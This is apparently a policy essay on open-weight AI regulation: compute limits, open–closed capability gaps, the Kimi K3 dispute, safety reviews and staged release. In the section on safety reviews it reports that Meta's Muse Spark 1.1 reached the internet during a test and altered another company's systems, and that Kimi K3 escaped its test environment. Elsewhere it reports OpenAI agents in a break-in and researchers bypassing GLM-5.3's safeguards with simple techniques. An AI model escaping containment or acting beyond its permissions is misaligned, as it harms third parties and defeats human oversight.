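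Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In some experiments it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, though one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It seems less promising for hacking, because securing a network takes much the same knowledge as breaking into one.

Further training can also make a published model more capable. In October 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first closed one that scored as well. On that measure, Kimi K3 matched the closed models of late April, and K3.1 Pro matched one from 1 September. Moonshot therefore gained about four months of frontier progress from roughly three months of extra work on an existing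 model. An outsider with the same weights would probably gain less, because it would have less data and computing power.

### One permitted model over three years

The permitted model from the first example has 100 billion parameters and took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just under a limit of 10²⁵. Its developer publishes it in January 2027, as the combined proposal requires. Inspectors have tested it with its refusals removed and found nothing alarming. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 50 gigabytes and fit on a single H100.

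Suppose further training and better tools improve the model each year as much as doubling its training compute would have. This rate is an assumption, since the eight-month halving time used earlier applies to models trained from scratch. By January 2028 the model performs like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have been illegal to build. By January 2030 it performs like one trained with 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than seven times the limit, although nobody has done a large training run.

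If a developer keeps a model closed, only the developer can improve it, and a regulator can require a new test each time. The MIRI draft would cap further training at 10²³ FLOP per run, but the 16 H100s that it lets anyone keep unmonitored could reach that cap in about ten weeks. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice if the chips' owner kept training past it.

### Does an open tier need a lower limit?

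It usually does. Let D be the amount of training compute at which a model becomes too dangerous for the public to have, g the factor by which people improve a released model each year, and T the number of years it has to stay safe. The limit on the original training should then be

D / gᵀ.

If D is 10²⁵ and g is 2, an open model that has to stay safe for three years can be trained with at most 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a regulator retests a closed model every year and can withdraw it, T is only one year and the limit is 5 × 10²⁴, four times as high, assuming nobody steals the weights. For an open model that has to stay safe for ten years, the limit falls to about 10²², the level below which the MIRI draft doesn't require developers to report training.

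The ten-year figure is probably too strict, because improvements to the same weights will eventually run out and defences improve too. If better defences raised D by 50% each year, the three-year limit would be about 4.2 × 10²⁴. But for a danger with no good defence, D would hardly rise.

The combined proposal's single limit is therefore hard to set. A limit of 5 × 10²⁴ would force companies to publish models that are safe only on their own servers, while a limit of 1.25 × 10²⁴ would ban those models even though a regulated company could run them safely. A law with three tiers would work better. Developers would publish the smallest models, need a licence to run medium-sized ones as closed services, and be barred from building anything larger. This would allow some of the closed products that the combined proposal was meant to remove, but only in the middle tier.

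Supporters of the combined proposal have a good reply for the first few years. Anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A new model trained under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably be weaker at first, so publishing it would give attackers little they don't already have. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ FLOP to match K3.1 Pro with today's methods. If the compute needed halves every eight months, permitted models would catch up after about 27 months, and publishing them would then start to add dangers. A government could begin with a fairly high limit for open models, provided it lowered the limit before permitted models caught up.

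### How far behind are open models?

The danger of open release and the value of a licence both depend on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, estimated it for Epoch AI in October, before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. Their leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July the UK AI Security Institute had tested two slightly older open models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

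Open models may be further behind than the short estimates suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions and finds a gap of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for questions they have seen, even unintentionally. Raschka's figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap between the best downloadable models and the best existing ones is probably larger.

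### A licence that covers only closed models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published weights that matched it on 4 November, 64 days later. If an American law had required a 60-day review of closed models and exempted open ones, Fable 5.1 would have come out on 31 October. The open model would have followed four days later. (It might have taken longer if Moonshot had relied on access to American models to catch up.)

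A licence that covered only closed models would regulate the models that are easiest to monitor and withdraw, while exempting open models, which nobody can recall. It would also give customers a reason to move to open models, which they could get sooner and without restrictions. If the licence were strict, the most capable model available to the public might well be an open one.

Limiting access to a closed model gave defenders a useful head start in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. An open model with similar hacking abilities arrived about five months later. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*,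 which argued in June that open models had caught up so much that limits on access to models like Mythos no longer mattered much.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a political fight in Washington. White House officials said Moonshot had copied the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model by training on its answers (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge*, 2026). An official also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that the US had banned it from buying, but Nvidia's chief disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

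The administration already had several plans from the previous year. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Axios, lists four:

- put several Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so that American companies would need a licence to use their technology
- publish official warnings about the laboratories' security risks
- let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for any incident
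- restrict Chinese open models under the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains

Officials who feared that too much regulation would hold back AI had blocked all four plans. By July 2026 some of those officials had left and Chinese models had improved, so the plans' supporters tried again. They also had quieter options short of a ban. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings.

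David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that two closed laboratories with most of the market's revenue were trying to use the government to remove their open competitors. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter against a ban. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Microsoft published the industry letter two days later. Its signatories conceded that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions of a released model, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

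JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues that a ban on Chinese models would need rules for cases where an American company runs one on its own servers, or where an American start-up improves one and a European firm hosts the result. Schnapper-Casteras would rather prosecute fraud and the theft of trade secrets, control access to chips, and let the government choose what it buys. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, adds that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

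No general ban followed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The House chairmen's report in November took up a narrower ban, for federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The dispute over Moonshot mixed up at least three complaints. If the company broke export controls or copied a model illegally, the US can punish it without restricting open weights. Dependence on a Chinese supplier is a reason to fund alternatives. Only the danger of the model itself is a reason to restrict access to it, and that reason would apply equally to an American model with the same abilities.

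### Should safety reviews cover open models?

The administration's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that this makes little sense, using Meta as the main example. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which is hardly a reason to test that model less. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, but didn't break into anyone else's systems.

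The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless, because attackers will remove its safeguards after it passes. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, but this only partly answers the objection, since the owner of a closed model can repair it or cut off the user. It would be better to test the open model in the condition in which attackers will use it. Casper and colleagues call for such tests, in which examiners modify the model themselves before measuring what it can do.

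Timing also matters, because a test done after the weights are published can warn defenders but can't stop anyone from getting the model. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, matched those of a closed model from February. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights on 16 June.

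MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open models that fail, and thinks it could enforce the ban through the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. This answers part of Uko's objection. Kimi K3 needs about 18 H100s, so most people who wanted to run it would have to rent them from a company that obeys the law. But the 100-billion-parameter model in the example needs only one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). A ban on running a dangerous model could therefore work for only about a year, which is a good reason to test before release.

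MacCarthy would require every model, open or closed, foreign or American, to pass the review before it could be sold in the US, and would use this requirement as leverage in safety talks with China. This seems fairer than a rule based on nationality, but it gives the US less leverage over companies that give their models away, since they may have few American sales to lose.

### Defenders and attackers

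Open models clearly help defenders. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but hosted models blocked the work. It used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems instead, according to the Atlantic Council. A closed provider's safeguards can't always distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and in an emergency the investigator may not have time to contest the block.

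Researchers also benefit from open weights. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research, and Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety studies of a model near the frontier. Outside AI research, *Unbundling AI Openness* cites a study at a Boston hospital in which an open Llama model suggested diagnoses for complex cases about as well as the leading closed models.

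Open models are also being misused. Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails, on an open model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers cannot withdraw the models being used in these ways.

The record so far is less clear for cyberattacks. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. They succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This shows what the model can do when researchers use it, but an attacker would also have to reach victims and avoid being caught.

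Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if the weights of Mythos had been public in April. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, there was little public sign of unusual harm. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", then followed. Lambert largely keeps his earlier view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but he is more worried. The disclosures are hard to interpret because defenders would also find more flaws by looking harder with AI, and both attackers and defenders can use closed models too.

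Open release seems easiest to justify where defenders can fix a weakness soon after they learn about it. They often can in software, though hospitals and small businesses can take months to install an update. Quick fixes are much rarer in biology because the human body cannot be patched like software, so a model that could substantially help someone make a pathogen should stay closed even if it had many good uses.

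### Slower and partial release

Developers and governments have several compromises between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing:

| Approach | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Selected users find faults before the public gets the weights | Developers can't fix copies after the last stage |
| Release after a delay | Defenders have time to prepare | Little use against a danger with no defence |
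| Release only after tests | Models with known dangers stay closed | Later methods can create new dangers |
| Openness of some components | Outsiders can check how the developer made the model | Users still depend on the developer to run it |

Z.ai tried the first two with GLM-5.3 in August, when it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and argued that small security teams should have the same tools as large ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published the weights under a licence with very few restrictions.

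The two weeks did not produce lasting safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result is consistent with an earlier evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in that evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Early access was probably the more useful part of Z.ai's plan, because partners could start repairing software before attackers had the model.

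A short wait between offering a model as a hosted service and releasing its weights is becoming fairly normal. Moonshot began hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Twelve days is too short for much defensive work. If software companies need three months to fix the flaws a model can find and their customers need another month to install the fixes, the delay should be at least four months. A regulator could set the release date according to how repairs are progressing, though a company that wanted to keep its weights closed would then benefit from slow repairs.

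*Beyond the Binary* proposes several levels of access, with more openness for models that developers can show to be safe. Most models could stay fully open. For riskier ones, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as researchers apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could study the model in a secure environment without receiving a copy. The secure environment seems much safer. If 200 approved groups held copies and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 87%.

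Tests before release fit best with licensing. A regulator could examine the model without its safeguards, try training it further on dangerous subjects, and allow open release only if it stayed well below the danger level. A model that failed could still get a licence as a closed service. *Beyond the Binary* asks whether AI will eventually become so capable that no level of openness is safe for some models. Companies would keep those models closed under a licensing system, but under the combined proposal the government would have to forbid them or give up the rule that everything permitted is public.

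Governments could also require developers to disclose information about a model without requiring them to release its weights. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, so a legal duty to provide one would give outsiders information they rarely get now. It would also carry far less risk than releasing the weights.
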